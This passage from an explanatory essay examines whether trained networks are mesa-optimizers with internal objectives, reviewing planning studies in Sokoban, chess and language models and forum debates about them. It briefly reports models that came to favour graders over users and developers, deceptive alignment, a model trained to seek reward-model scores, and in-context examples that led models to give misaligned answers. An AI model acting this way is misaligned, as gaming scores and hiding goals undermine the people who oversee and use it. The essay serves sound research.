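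An agent's behavioural objective is the objective its behaviour appears to serve. More exactly, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that the behaviour maximizes. Every object has a behavioural objective in this sense, but a bottle cap's may only restate how a bottle cap behaves.

When the visible and hidden tests agree, the same patches do best on all three objectives. If a visible test is wrong, an agent with this mesa-objective will write a patch that satisfies the wrong test and fails the hidden ones. An agent that has acquired the habit of editing code until the test report shows no failures will do the same, without comparing any patches. The agent's behaviour when the tests disagree can therefore rule out some behavioural objectives, but it cannot show whether the agent has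 a mesa-objective.

### A transformer that fits a line to its context

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, apply the term to something much more modest. They trained small transformers to predict the next item in sequences produced by artificial systems. In the simplest systems, a fixed linear rule turns each item into the next, and the network has to work out the rule from the items so far. Their hypothesis is that the network fits a small model to the context by gradient descent, the method that training itself uses. This happens in the activations, while the weights stay fixed.

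If the items are single numbers, the small model is a slope φ that multiplies each item to predict the next. The mesa-objective is the squared error of these predictions on the context:

L(φ) = ½ × sum of (next item − φ × current item)²

Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, which gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent changes the slope as follows:

new φ = old φ + 0.1 × sum of current item × (next item − old φ × current item)

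The slope starts at 0, and the first step raises it to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1.0. The predictions are then too low by 1 and 2, so the second step adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2, the slope that fits both pairs exactly.

| Steps taken | Slope φ | Error L(φ) | Prediction for the item after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4 |
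| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | 7 |

An attention layer can do the first step in a single operation. It compares the current item with each earlier one, uses the result to weight the item that followed, and adds up the weighted items. For this sequence, that gives 0.1 × [2 × (1 × 4) + 4 × (2 × 4)] = 4, which is the prediction in the second row. von Oswald and colleagues prove the equivalence for a simplified form of attention and show that a deep enough stack of layers can approach the best fit.

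The calculation gives the right prediction without producing the slope (1.0) or the error (2.5) as separate numbers. The network is doing gradient descent on the error, but it isn't clear that it "explicitly represents" the error, as the 2019 definition requires.

Minimizing this error isn't a goal about the world either. L(φ) measures how well a slope fits numbers that are already in the context. The network then uses the slope to predict the next item, and nothing inside it scores the effects of that prediction. If writing 5 instead of 8 would make the rest of the sequence easier to predict, a system that aimed for low error in the long run would have a reason to write 5. This network would not, because L(φ) only adds up errors on items it has already seen. A spreadsheet minimizes a similar error when it fits a trend line to past sales, without aiming to affect future sales.

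### What the trained networks matched

The evidence that training produces this procedure is strongest for the simplest network, a single layer of simplified attention. Its trained weights were very close to those in the proof, and its outputs almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent when the starting slope and step size were also learned.

For deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues rely on less direct evidence. As the context grew, the error of standard transformers with three and seven attention layers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of a more elaborate version of the procedure. They tuned that procedure to predict well, not to imitate the networks, which makes the match more impressive. They also trained linear probes, which are simple readouts, to recover the next item from the networks' activations. The probes were more accurate at later layers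 and with longer contexts, as one would expect if each layer improved the fit.

But almost any method that refines a prediction layer by layer would produce that pattern in the probes. The researchers compared their account with one alternative, in which the network finds similar items earlier in the context and copies what followed them. That method predicts badly when each item contains many numbers, and the fitted model does not. This is evidence against simple copying, but it does not rule out other methods. The researchers also found a compact formula for their deep simplified network, with 16 parameters per attention head instead of 3,200, but they concede that the formula is hard to interpret as mesa-optimization.

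The researchers chose the systems that generated all of these sequences, and in each system a linear rule fits either the items or some transformation of them. Squared error is the natural criterion for such data. But no single linear rule fits a novel or a bug report, and a language model's training score is based on the probabilities of tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues limit their conclusion to the settings they considered. In a workshop abstract for the work, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues offer the bolder hypothesis that the strong performance of transformers in general stems from an architectural bias towards mesa-optimization.

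It is difficult to extend the gradient descent account directly from networks trained on synthetic sequences to language models. Min and colleagues found that random labels in a prompt barely lowered language models' accuracy on familiar tasks, whereas a procedure that learned only from the pairs in the context would have dropped to chance. Gradient descent could tolerate random labels if it started from a good mapping and took small steps, and the networks trained on synthetic sequences did learn their starting point. In that case, though, the optimization would explain little of the model's success, because most of it would come from the starting point.

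Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which is that fitting a regression to the context is not agentic behaviour. A network could fit the regression perfectly without having any plans.

### Search and control

The 2019 definition also drew the opposite criticism, that it is too narrow. In *Selection vs Control*, an essay written in response, Demski distinguishes two things that people call optimization. A selection process, such as a search for good network weights, can construct a candidate, get feedback on it and try another, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as steering a missile, takes one path through the world, and each action affects which options remain. Bandit problems also count as control, even though the arms stay the same, because the player receives the payoff from every pull.

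Only selection fits the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. Demski points out that this excludes some very effective systems. A plant achieves complicated results in a complicated environment, though no target seems to be represented anywhere in it. A guided missile may even have a simple model of where its target is moving, but if it calculates its course from a formula without comparing alternatives, it would have no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense. A chess program is both a controller and a selector, since it plays one game from start to finish but chooses each move by examining many. Demski thinks systems begin to seem like agents somewhere before the chess program's stage.

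If the Django agent were a controller, it could respond to each kind of test report with the kind of edit that usually fixes it, then run the tests again. It could repair thousands of bugs this way without comparing two patches. Coding agents also make selection and control harder to tell apart, because they can easily try a patch, test it and undo it. The whole episode then looks like selection, but the program that scores the patches by running the tests is outside the network.

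The case for a looser definition is that people mostly care about which outcomes a system steers toward, and a system can steer toward an outcome without searching. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

If the definition is loosened to include any system that reliably brings about some result, however, then a thermostat has an internal objective, and saying that a coding agent has one adds little to the observation that it repairs code. There would also be nothing to look for inside the system. An observer would have to infer the objective from behaviour, as with the behavioural objective, and several different objectives might fit equally well. Demski does not choose between the definitions but recommends studying both kinds of process,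 and suggests that the difference may lie partly in whether one analyses a system from outside or from inside.

### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Games are the easiest place to study whether training can produce selection inside a network, because researchers know what a plan looks like there. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that Jiang and colleagues also used, is a good choice because a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. The network learned by model-free RL and has no built-in model of the game, but it does three rounds of computation before every move.

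The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained linear probes on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network itself must have computed much of this information. The predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps before acting, the recovered plans became more accurate with each extra round of computation.

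The researchers then altered the plans in 200 hand-made levels where the player could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and normally took the short one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the player towards the long one. Depending on the layer, the player solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% for random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, which had a short and a long route for a box, the corresponding figures were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

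This is good evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, since it consists of examples in which the recovered plan changes from an obvious route to a longer one when the obvious route is blocked. The study did not identify an internal objective that scores plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied a network of the same design and found that individual channels, which are grids of activations with one number per square, store future moves directly. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Erasing the stored values in the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

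They also described how the network builds a plan. Its weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from each box and backwards from each target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another can form. When two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good paths, both were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers cut the connections between the competing channels, both paths stayed active.

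Competition between alternative paths is a form of search, and it is much better documented than any search yet found in a language model. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They regard the activation along a path as a learned value function, which measures how good each move is, because targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the network uses it to choose.

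How explicit this objective is remains debatable. During training, the agent lost 0.1 of reward for each step, but the activations along a path do not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box and the target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. So the network represents which squares lead to a target, but its preference for short routes comes from the timing of the computation. That preference is more like the behaviour of Demski's plant than an objective used in a search.

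The network therefore searches and represents at least part of an objective. A stronger test of the objective would be to copy the network's internal signal for a target onto an empty square. If the network then planned a route to that square, the signal would be part of what it uses to score its plans.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It is a transformer with 109 million weights that proposes a move after a single pass over the board, and even without the search program it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version of it does not, assuming that simple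 rules of thumb would not be enough to solve them.

In the researchers' example, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about the rook move. To test this, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, and recorded the network's activations. They then inserted the activations for one square into a normal run. Replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the correct first move unusually sharply. In the tenth layer, the average drop was equivalent to the probability of that move falling from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, even the most influential other square in each puzzle had less than a third of this effect on the log odds.

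The network also has an attention head that carries information from the square of the third move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention values to zero, in this head, reduced the odds it gave the correct move at least as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 18% would. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

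These results show look-ahead but not search, because a network could follow only the most promising line without comparing it with others. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network makes such comparisons. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) gives some evidence that the same network considers several sequences of moves, and finds that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network's use of look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

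The objective is harder to locate. The network has a separate output that estimates the probability of winning, so it clearly contains something like a score. But Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the part that chooses moves learns to reproduce how often the engine's search program visited each move. Because that program does search and score, the network could have learned its preferences by imitation, without using the estimate of winning to choose its own moves.

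Sandmann and colleagues found positions in which the network's moves and this estimate disagree. They read off the move the network would have chosen at each layer, and in many puzzles a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. With filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they counted 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The forgotten puzzles also showed the signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. The correct move involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead.

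The researchers played both moves in each forgotten puzzle and ran the network on the resulting positions. Its estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move in 97.0% of the puzzles. The final layers had apparently favoured safe play. The researchers recovered the correct move in 71.7% of cases by pushing the activations away from features connected with safety.

Leela thus looks ahead, probably compares lines of play to some extent, and has an internal estimate of success, but it can choose a move that goes against all of these. The claim that a model pursues an internal objective requires that the objective determine what the model chooses. Finding a planner and a score in the same network shows this only if changing the score also changes the choice.

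### Rhymes planned in advance

Language models produce one token at a time, but they may still plan ahead. A rhyming couplet is a simple test, because a model that plans can choose the last word of a line first and build the rest of the line around it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the alternative improvisation, in which the model finds a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

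The same paper describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They gave the model a first line ending in "grab it" and found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. The paper proposes that a model plans if it represents a future token early and this representation causally influences the tokens leading up to it.

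*Where's the Plan?* (2026) later made the test stricter by separating places in the network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places that control it. For instance, a model that has read a line ending in "fright" may write a next line ending in "night". An experimenter can replace the activations at one place with those from a run aimed at a different rhyme. The place counts as a "causally active planning site" only if the ending changes to match the new rhyme. The distinction matters because "fright" is already in the context, so a probe might detect its sound even if there is no plan.

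*What's the plan?* (2026) also looks at how a plan shapes the words before the rhyme. It calls planning successful if the early representation influences the final word and also leads to intermediate words that make the final word more likely. It reports evidence of such planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, so the ability does not seem limited to the largest models.

The rhyme studies show a represented plan and possibly a limited search, but they fall short of the 2019 definition because they don't show a represented objective that scores the options. The two candidates in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that a model can keep more than one option open, but nobody has shown that it rates them against each other. The ending "grab it" might simply activate words that sound like it, and the more strongly activated word might then steer the sentence. To show a search, an experimenter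 would need to find a quantity that tracks how well each word suits the line, then change it and see whether the model switches words. Showing that the model represents an objective would take further evidence.

Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. The two rhyme studies from 2026 do not settle the question, because choosing a word ten tokens ahead is very different from choosing a repair strategy for a large program.

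### Plans written in the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose that the Django agent writes down three possible patches, notes how each would handle an empty list, and picks the one that handles it correctly. The written text contains a search through candidates with a stated criterion. *What's the plan?* would call this explicit planning, because the plan is part of the model's output, and reserves "implicit" for plans in the activations.

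Whether an explicit plan is also internal depends on what counts as the system. The plan is outside the network that computes each token, in text that the network writes and then reads back, but it is inside the whole agent, which includes the context. The 2019 definition is based on the algorithm a system physically implements, and an agent's algorithm includes reading its own notes. Some current usage also fits this broader reading. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calls a model a mesa-optimizer if it itself performs optimization, for example by planning to search for a good answer, and adds that next-word prediction can also produce such models.

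Whichever boundary one chooses, the written comparison has to affect the agent's choice to count as part of the selection. A model might settle on a patch first and then write a comparison that favours it. As with rerouting the Sokoban player, an experimenter could test this by intervening, here by editing the chain of thought before the agent chooses, so that the note on the second patch reads "handles the empty list" instead of "fails on the empty list". If the choice follows the edited notes, the comparison is part of the selection. If the agent picks the same patch regardless, something else determined the choice.

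Even when the notes control the choice, the score may come from the activations, where the network has to judge the patch before it can write "fails on the empty list". The network may do this by recognizing a familiar bug, without any search of its own. The agent as a whole would then be searching, though each step is an ordinary next-token prediction. The internal-objective claim would be true of the agent but not of the network, so anyone who makes the claim needs to specify which one they mean.

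### Goals taken from the prompt

In the example of the three patches, the criterion came from the bug report, and the couplet had to rhyme because the prompt asked for it. Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as whatever criterion the mesa-optimizer uses to select outputs, which seems to include a goal from the prompt. But they also describe it as something that training found and the programmers did not specify, and a goal that a user typed into the prompt does not fit that description well.

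One way to resolve this is to say that the mesa-objective changes with the prompt, so the agent has the objective "repair this bug" in one session and "translate this letter" in the next. The other is to say that the objective is always the same, something like "follow the prompt", and the prompt only specifies what that currently requires. In von Oswald and colleagues' networks, the weights similarly determine the form of the error, and the context supplies the numbers to fit.

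The two descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the agent follows every prompt faithfully, but they predict different behaviour when prompts are incomplete or conflict. If a developer's instruction conflicts with a user's, an agent that only adopts the latest goal would need another rule to choose between them, whereas an agent with a standing objective would use that objective to choose. An experimenter could vary the requested goal across many tasks and look for a preference that stays the same. If the agent always chooses the patch that passes the visible tests, even when the prompt asks it to ignore them, passing tests is a better candidate for its own objective than anything in the prompt.

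Højmark and colleagues came close to this design with their copies of a model that increasingly put the supposed taste of graders above that of users and developers. Such a preference comes from training, not from the request. Arguments about deceptive alignment concern objectives of this sort, because a model has no goal to protect from later training if its goal disappears with each prompt. But the experiment measured only which style the copies chose, not whether they represented a grader's score and compared the two styles against it. It is therefore evidence of a behavioural objective but does not establish the mesa-objective.

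## Why none of the four claims implies the next

The Django agent adapts to test reports, but it doesn't follow that RL taught it to adapt. Even if RL did, the agent need not contain an RL algorithm. And even if it contains one, and RL algorithms optimize for reward, the agent need not have an objective of its own. Each of these conclusions might be true, but the claim before it doesn't prove it. A single system that satisfies one claim and fails the next is enough to show that the first doesn't imply the second, and such systems are easy to construct.

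### Counterexamples

Transformers learn a simple form of copying early in pre-training. When a token comes up again in the context, the network raises the probability of whatever followed it last time. A small model that has read the invented name "Zorvath Quill" is more likely to write "Quill" after the next "Zorvath". Suppose developers then train this model by RL on arithmetic questions, each in a fresh context that contains nothing useful. The model still copies names afterwards, so it adapts to its context, but it learned to do this in pre-training and not through RL.

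The meta-learning claim is still true of this model's pre-training, because copying helped it predict text. But if we imagine Demski's weather forecaster as a program that someone wrote by hand, it adapts to a run of rainy days without ever having been trained, so the meta-learning claim is not true of it.

The next step, from meta-learning to an RL algorithm, fails when the context contains something more useful than rewards. Suppose one of ten closed boxes holds a prize worth 1, and every box contains a slip of paper with the number of the winning box. The prize stays in the same box for three episodes, and the agent opens one box per episode. An agent that follows the slip finds the prize with probability 0.1 in the first episode and with certainty in the next two, for an average total of 2.1. An agent that ignores the slips and uses only its rewards to rule out boxes averages 0.1 + 0.2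 + 0.3 = 0.6. Meta-RL on such tasks therefore strongly favours following the slip. Rewards shape the agent's weights during training, but the trained agent does not use the rewards in its context to adapt. It would still open the right box if an experimenter falsified all of them.

Hangman and Wordle, two of the games Lin and colleagues trained their model on, resemble the boxes in this respect. A player learns much more from the letters revealed so far than from a lost game.

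Lin and colleagues would still call the box-opener's policy an RL algorithm, because they define an online RL algorithm as any mapping, possibly random, from histories to action probabilities. This definition suits a theorist who wants to compare every possible method by its regret. Under it, meta-learning implies an RL algorithm, but only trivially, since even an agent that always presses the same button counts as one.

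For the step from an RL algorithm to an internal objective, take a bandit player that stores one number, the probability p of pulling arm A. When A pays, p moves a tenth of the way towards 1. When B pays, p moves a tenth of the way towards 0. A pull that pays nothing leaves p unchanged. If A pays twice in a row, p rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and then to 0.595. With arms that pay with probability 0.8 and 0.2, the average change per pull is

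p × 0.8 × 0.1(1 − p) − (1 − p) × 0.2 × 0.1p = 0.06p(1 − p)

This is positive unless p is already 0 or 1, so the player tends to drift towards the better arm. Reversing the rewards would reverse the drift. The rule is an RL algorithm, closely related to the one that adjusts a coding agent's weights. But the player chooses an arm by drawing a random number, without estimating or comparing the arms' rewards.

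Some other RL algorithms come closer to having an objective. For example, an agent that estimates each arm's value and always pulls the arm with the higher estimate chooses between options by a score. Whether comparing two stored numbers counts as search depends on the definition of search, so anyone who argues from an inner RL algorithm to an internal objective has to say which algorithm they mean.

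An internal objective doesn't require learning either. For example, a route planner picks the shortest delivery route on a fixed map. If a bridge on that route closes, the planner will keep sending the driver to it.

| System | Adaptation | Meta-learning | RL algorithm | Internal objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster written by hand | True | False | False | False |
| Small model that copies names, after RL on arithmetic | True | True of pre-training, false of RL | False | False |
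| Box-opener that follows the slip, trained by meta-RL | True | True | False | False |
| Bandit player with one stored probability, trained by meta-RL | True | True | True | False |
| Route planner with a fixed map | False | False | False | True |

Some implications hold in the other direction. The meta-learning claim implies the adaptation claim, because if training produced an ability to adapt, the model has that ability. The RL-algorithm claim also implies the adaptation claim. It does not imply the meta-learning claim, however, because a programmer could set a network's weights by hand so that it follows the bandit player's rule.

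### The dispute over Botvinick's networks

People rarely set out all four claims in a real argument. One argument that came close appeared on a forum for alignment researchers in 2020, in Adam Scholl's notes on an interview with Matt Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind. Botvinick had worked on the 2018 study of the prefrontal cortex with Jane Wang and colleagues. He said his group was surprised to find that the activity of their RL-trained network had itself become a learning algorithm. In his view, "you can't stop it" from happening whenever a system has a memory, RL shapes that memory, and the training tasks are related.

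The main evidence was that the network kept improving after the researchers froze its weights. In a bandit task that alternated between stable and volatile payoffs, it also learned faster in the volatile periods, as people do. Its learning rate was very different from that of the algorithm that trained it.

Scholl took this to be "a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization" and tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce mesa-optimizers. His inference uses all four claims: the network improves with frozen weights, RL produced this ability, the ability is a second RL algorithm, and a learned RL algorithm is a learned optimizer.

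Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that the finding was "extremely basic RL theory". A bandit player cannot know the best arm in advance, so any good policy has to depend on the history of pulls and payoffs. If training finds good policies, it will find one that explores first and then settles on an arm. Shah also distinguished two senses of mesa-optimization. He called the study "~zero evidence" that a network's weights encode a search algorithm. The other sense is that a trained policy learns without further gradient descent, and he could not imagine how an intelligent system trained by deep RL could fail to do so.

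Bayes' rule shows why the evidence comes to roughly zero:

odds of search after the result = odds before × P(network improves | it searches) / P(network improves | it does not search)

Nearly every good policy for a bandit problem improves as it observes more results, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the odds barely change.

Shah was happy to say either that the network conditions on its observations or that training had given rise to a separate learning algorithm. He objected to the size of the conclusion that people drew. (In another comment he had denied that the network was learning in its activations, but he agreed once he had specified what he meant by "learning".)

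Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, agreed that the result was not new and was not evidence about the internal structure of models. Scholl found this puzzling, because that paper had described this line of research as the closest existing work to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, because a network can be the best available candidate for a mesa-optimizer even if nobody knows whether it is one.

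Hubinger also gave a reason to expect learning inside the network. An RL algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted, so if acting well requires learning something first, the model has to do that learning itself. Another participant objected that a task can require this kind of learning without requiring an inner RL algorithm. The objection seems right. Hubinger's argument supports the adaptation and meta-learning claims, but it doesn't establish the mechanism by which the model learns.

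The trained network's choices in the two-step task do not establish that it searches. Scholl thought they sounded like search because the network seemed to know where each choice usually led, and this is a better argument than its improvement with frozen weights. However, a fixed rule can produce the same choices. After a usual transition, the player repeats its first choice if it got a reward and switches if it did not. After an unusual transition, it does the opposite. A player with this rule appears to plan, although it only checks whether the last transition was usual and whether it got a reward. The trained network may do much more than this.

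Scholl joked that he was becoming a "search panpsychist", who sees search in almost everything. Shah answered that on that view, any generally intelligent policy trained by deep RL is a mesa-optimizer by definition. Discovering that such a policy is a mesa-optimizer would then provide no new information.

Demski, who had joined the discussion with his own post, first called the result significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common. After Shah's criticism he called it a small amount of evidence, but he was still more worried than before. He placed systems on a spectrum from "just learning the task" to "learning to learn", with no clear boundary between them. A network that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is falls near the first end. Systems near the second end can pick up new tasks as they go, so their training data constrain their behaviour less, and they have more room to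 pursue an unintended goal competently. Demski saw no reason to expect systems to stop moving toward the second end, and Shah found this reasonable.

But Demski's spectrum is about how much a system can learn from its context, and a system can move along it without acquiring an objective. He made this point with the weather example, in which even a very adaptable forecaster only forecasts. In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he says the standard definition of an inner optimizer requires explicit search to serve an objective, and that he is unsure when researchers should focus so narrowly. He and Shah had differed over how surprising the experiment's result was and how much it should change anyone's expectations, but by the end they hardly disagreed about what it had shown.

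### Sharkey's argument that inner RL is the default

Lee Sharkey put forward a more careful version of the inference in Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023). His argument has five steps:

1. An agent can learn an inner RL algorithm if its observations carry information about reward and about its past actions, it has a memory, and it trains on a distribution of tasks.
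2. Ordinary RL usually meets these conditions.
3. Inner RL is therefore common.
4. Inner RL is a form of learned optimization.
5. Agents with inner RL will probably learn to plan as developers scale them up.

The second step is the most original. Sharkey argues that even a single maze is a distribution of tasks if the agent's starting position varies, its memory starts in a random state, or its choices are partly random, because the agent must then cope with many different situations. He admits that this point is "somewhat pedantic". Agents without an internal memory can sometimes use their surroundings as memory.

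Varied situations do not always require learning, however. If the maze never changes and the agent can see where it is, a fixed table with one move for each square will get it to the exit from any starting position. Inner RL becomes useful when the tasks differ in ways the agent cannot see at first, as the layouts did in Duan and colleagues' mazes. The third step requires Sharkey's conditions to make inner RL likely, but they only make it possible.

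Coding tasks do differ in ways hidden from the agent, such as where the bug is. But the agent can discover these differences by reading files and error messages, like the agent that reads slips in boxes, so its training need not produce an inner RL algorithm.

The fourth step depends on what "optimization" means. The bandit player with one stored number optimizes in the sense that its average reward rises, but it doesn't meet the 2019 definition because it does not search. Sharkey avoids the worst consequence of this ambiguity by treating planning as a separate step. He says inner RL "itself isn't the thing that we should be worried about", and that the main concern is agents that have learned to search or plan.

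For the fifth step he offers three indications, which he calls weak. Some RL agents behaved as if they planned, and there is evidence that the human prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning, runs an inner RL algorithm. He finds the third, a theoretical one, the most convincing. Meta-RL trains a policy to approximate the following quantity, written here for a finite set of tasks:

P(a is the best action | history) = sum over tasks of P(a is best | history, task) × P(task | history)

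Suppose that after one corridor an agent could be in maze X with probability 0.6, in Y with probability 0.3 or in Z with probability 0.1. Turning left is best in X and Z, and turning right is best in Y, so the formula gives 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. An agent could arrive at these numbers by planning, which would mean imagining each maze, working out the consequences of each turn there, and weighting the answers. But a network could also have learned to associate the look of that corridor with a 0.7 preference for left. Sharkey acknowledges that agents might learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum at once.

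He also asked for studies of how such agents work internally, and Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues have since provided some for the Sokoban network. Their results support his prediction that RL can produce planning without a planner in the code. They give less support to his idea that inner RL leads to planning, because the whole Sokoban board is visible and the network does not have to work out which puzzle it faces.

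Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that the argument mattered much for safety. He expected future general AI to come from model-based RL, with planning that its designers write into the code. Inner RL would then be something like the AI getting better at planning by reading a book on operations management. If the designers left planning out, Byrnes guessed, the system would not work well enough to build a sophisticated and dangerous planner inside itself. If they included it, the system might still build a misaligned planner by mistake, as people might with AI, but perhaps it could learn to guard against this. He acknowledged that he could not prove his view, and that evolution, which does no planning, had produced humans.

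Sharkey replied that he leaned the other way. He cited the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. He thought a learned planning algorithm might similarly be much better than a hand-written one. He held this view tentatively, and suggested that designers might also encourage a system to learn planning without forcing it to. Byrnes still thought a learned planner would be a lot worse.

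Neither position fits today's coding agents very well. Their training code contains no planner, yet they write plans in their chains of thought. Pre-training gives them many human plans to imitate, so their ability to plan does not show that RL alone would have produced it.

### The same steps in recent writing

*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, states that gradient descent on diverse tasks prefers "compact learned algorithms that implement their own internal search processes". One reason it gives is that an optimization algorithm takes less space than a lookup table with an answer for every situation. That is often true, but there are other options, such as the bandit player's rule, which is shorter than most search programs and works for any pair of arms. Another reason is that tasks requiring planning benefit from search. This is sensible, but it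 applies only to tasks that cannot be done well without planning.

Some people infer mesa-optimization from adaptation even more quickly. Brown and colleagues showed that GPT-3 does better with examples in its context, which is not evidence of search. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to seek high scores from a reward model, a network that grades answers during training. When someone asked in the online discussion whether the result was a mesa-optimizer, one person answered that every large language model since GPT-3 has been one, because they all do "search/optimization/learning" of the kind that Brown and colleagues described. Another called the trained model a mesa-optimizer only "in a weak sense", roughly like a model following strange and detailed instructions, except that it had memorized them.

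In a similar exchange on another forum page, one participant said that pre-training already finds a mesa-optimizer that does induction in context. The other preferred to call this "mere mesa-induction" and thought that even signs of planning ahead might only be part of making good predictions. The first accepted the new term, explaining that they considered induction a restricted type of optimization and had not meant to suggest agency.

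Technical papers can cause the same confusion without making the claim. Yang and colleagues say that their method trains a model to "learn to learn" by treating a sequence of episodes as "an inner optimization loop". The phrase describes how they arrange the training, in which later attempts can build on earlier ones, and does not imply that the network searches through plans between attempts. Jiang and colleagues use more neutral wording: the policy changes from episode to episode through "some adaptation strategy", which in their case is a written reflection.

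On the step to an internal objective, *Deep Learning for Physicists* says only that a model facing a wide variety of inputs "can" benefit from doing its own optimization instead of memorizing an answer for each situation, not that every such model will do so.

### When one claim is evidence for another

A claim can make another more likely without implying it. How much more likely depends on what else could explain the same observation.

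Adaptation is strong evidence of meta-learning when the network could not adapt before training, as with Duan and colleagues' networks. In a pre-trained language model, adaptation is weaker evidence of what RL added, unless the model now uses a kind of feedback that it ignored before RL.

Whether meta-learning is evidence for an RL algorithm depends on the training tasks. A useful test is how well an agent could have scored on them without looking at its rewards. In a bandit task it would do no better than chance, but in the game with the boxes it would score just as well. Most programming tasks are probably more like the box game.

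Evidence for an internal objective has to come from situations that a system without one would handle badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a maze-running agent searches through routes. The agent gets faster over several attempts. If 95% of both searching and non-searching agents would do that, the chance stays at 20%. The experimenter then tells the agent that a corridor has closed, and it takes the shortest detour on its first try. If 90% of searching agents would do this but only 30% of the others, the odds triple to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43%. The result would still not show what the agent's objective is, since an agent whose objective was the exit would take the same detour as one whose objective was something beside it.

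Hard and varied tasks may also favour both learning and search, because training cannot store a good answer for every situation in advance. If so, finding one in a capable system would be a reason to expect the other, even if neither causes the other. Demski's worry about learners could extend to planners in roughly this way. The strength of this argument depends on how often training solves hard tasks with search rather than heuristics, and researchers have so far examined only a few networks closely enough to tell.

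## Safety conclusions that need no internal objective

Some reasons for caution about letting an agent run unattended for a week follow from adaptation alone, and others from meta-learning or from sensitivity to scores. These reasons would hold even if no language model had ever contained a mesa-objective, so someone can decide whether to allow the run without knowing whether the agent has an objective of its own.

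### Why early steps do not certify later ones

An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour as its history grows. A ten-step test therefore gives no direct evidence of how the same agent responds to a history of a thousand steps, which may include failures, messages from other people and the agent's own mistakes. This argument requires only the adaptation claim.

Long runs are riskier even for an agent that ignores its context. Suppose that each step has a 0.05% chance of an unwanted action. The chance of at least one such action in n steps is

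1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

which is about 1% for 20 steps and 63% for 2,000. A tester could calculate the second figure from the first if the rate stayed constant. When an agent adapts, the rate can change with the context, so the calculation may be wrong in either direction.

Text in the context can also affect behaviour on unrelated subjects. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples from a narrow area led models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) to give misaligned answers to harmless questions on other subjects.

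### Drift from an assigned goal

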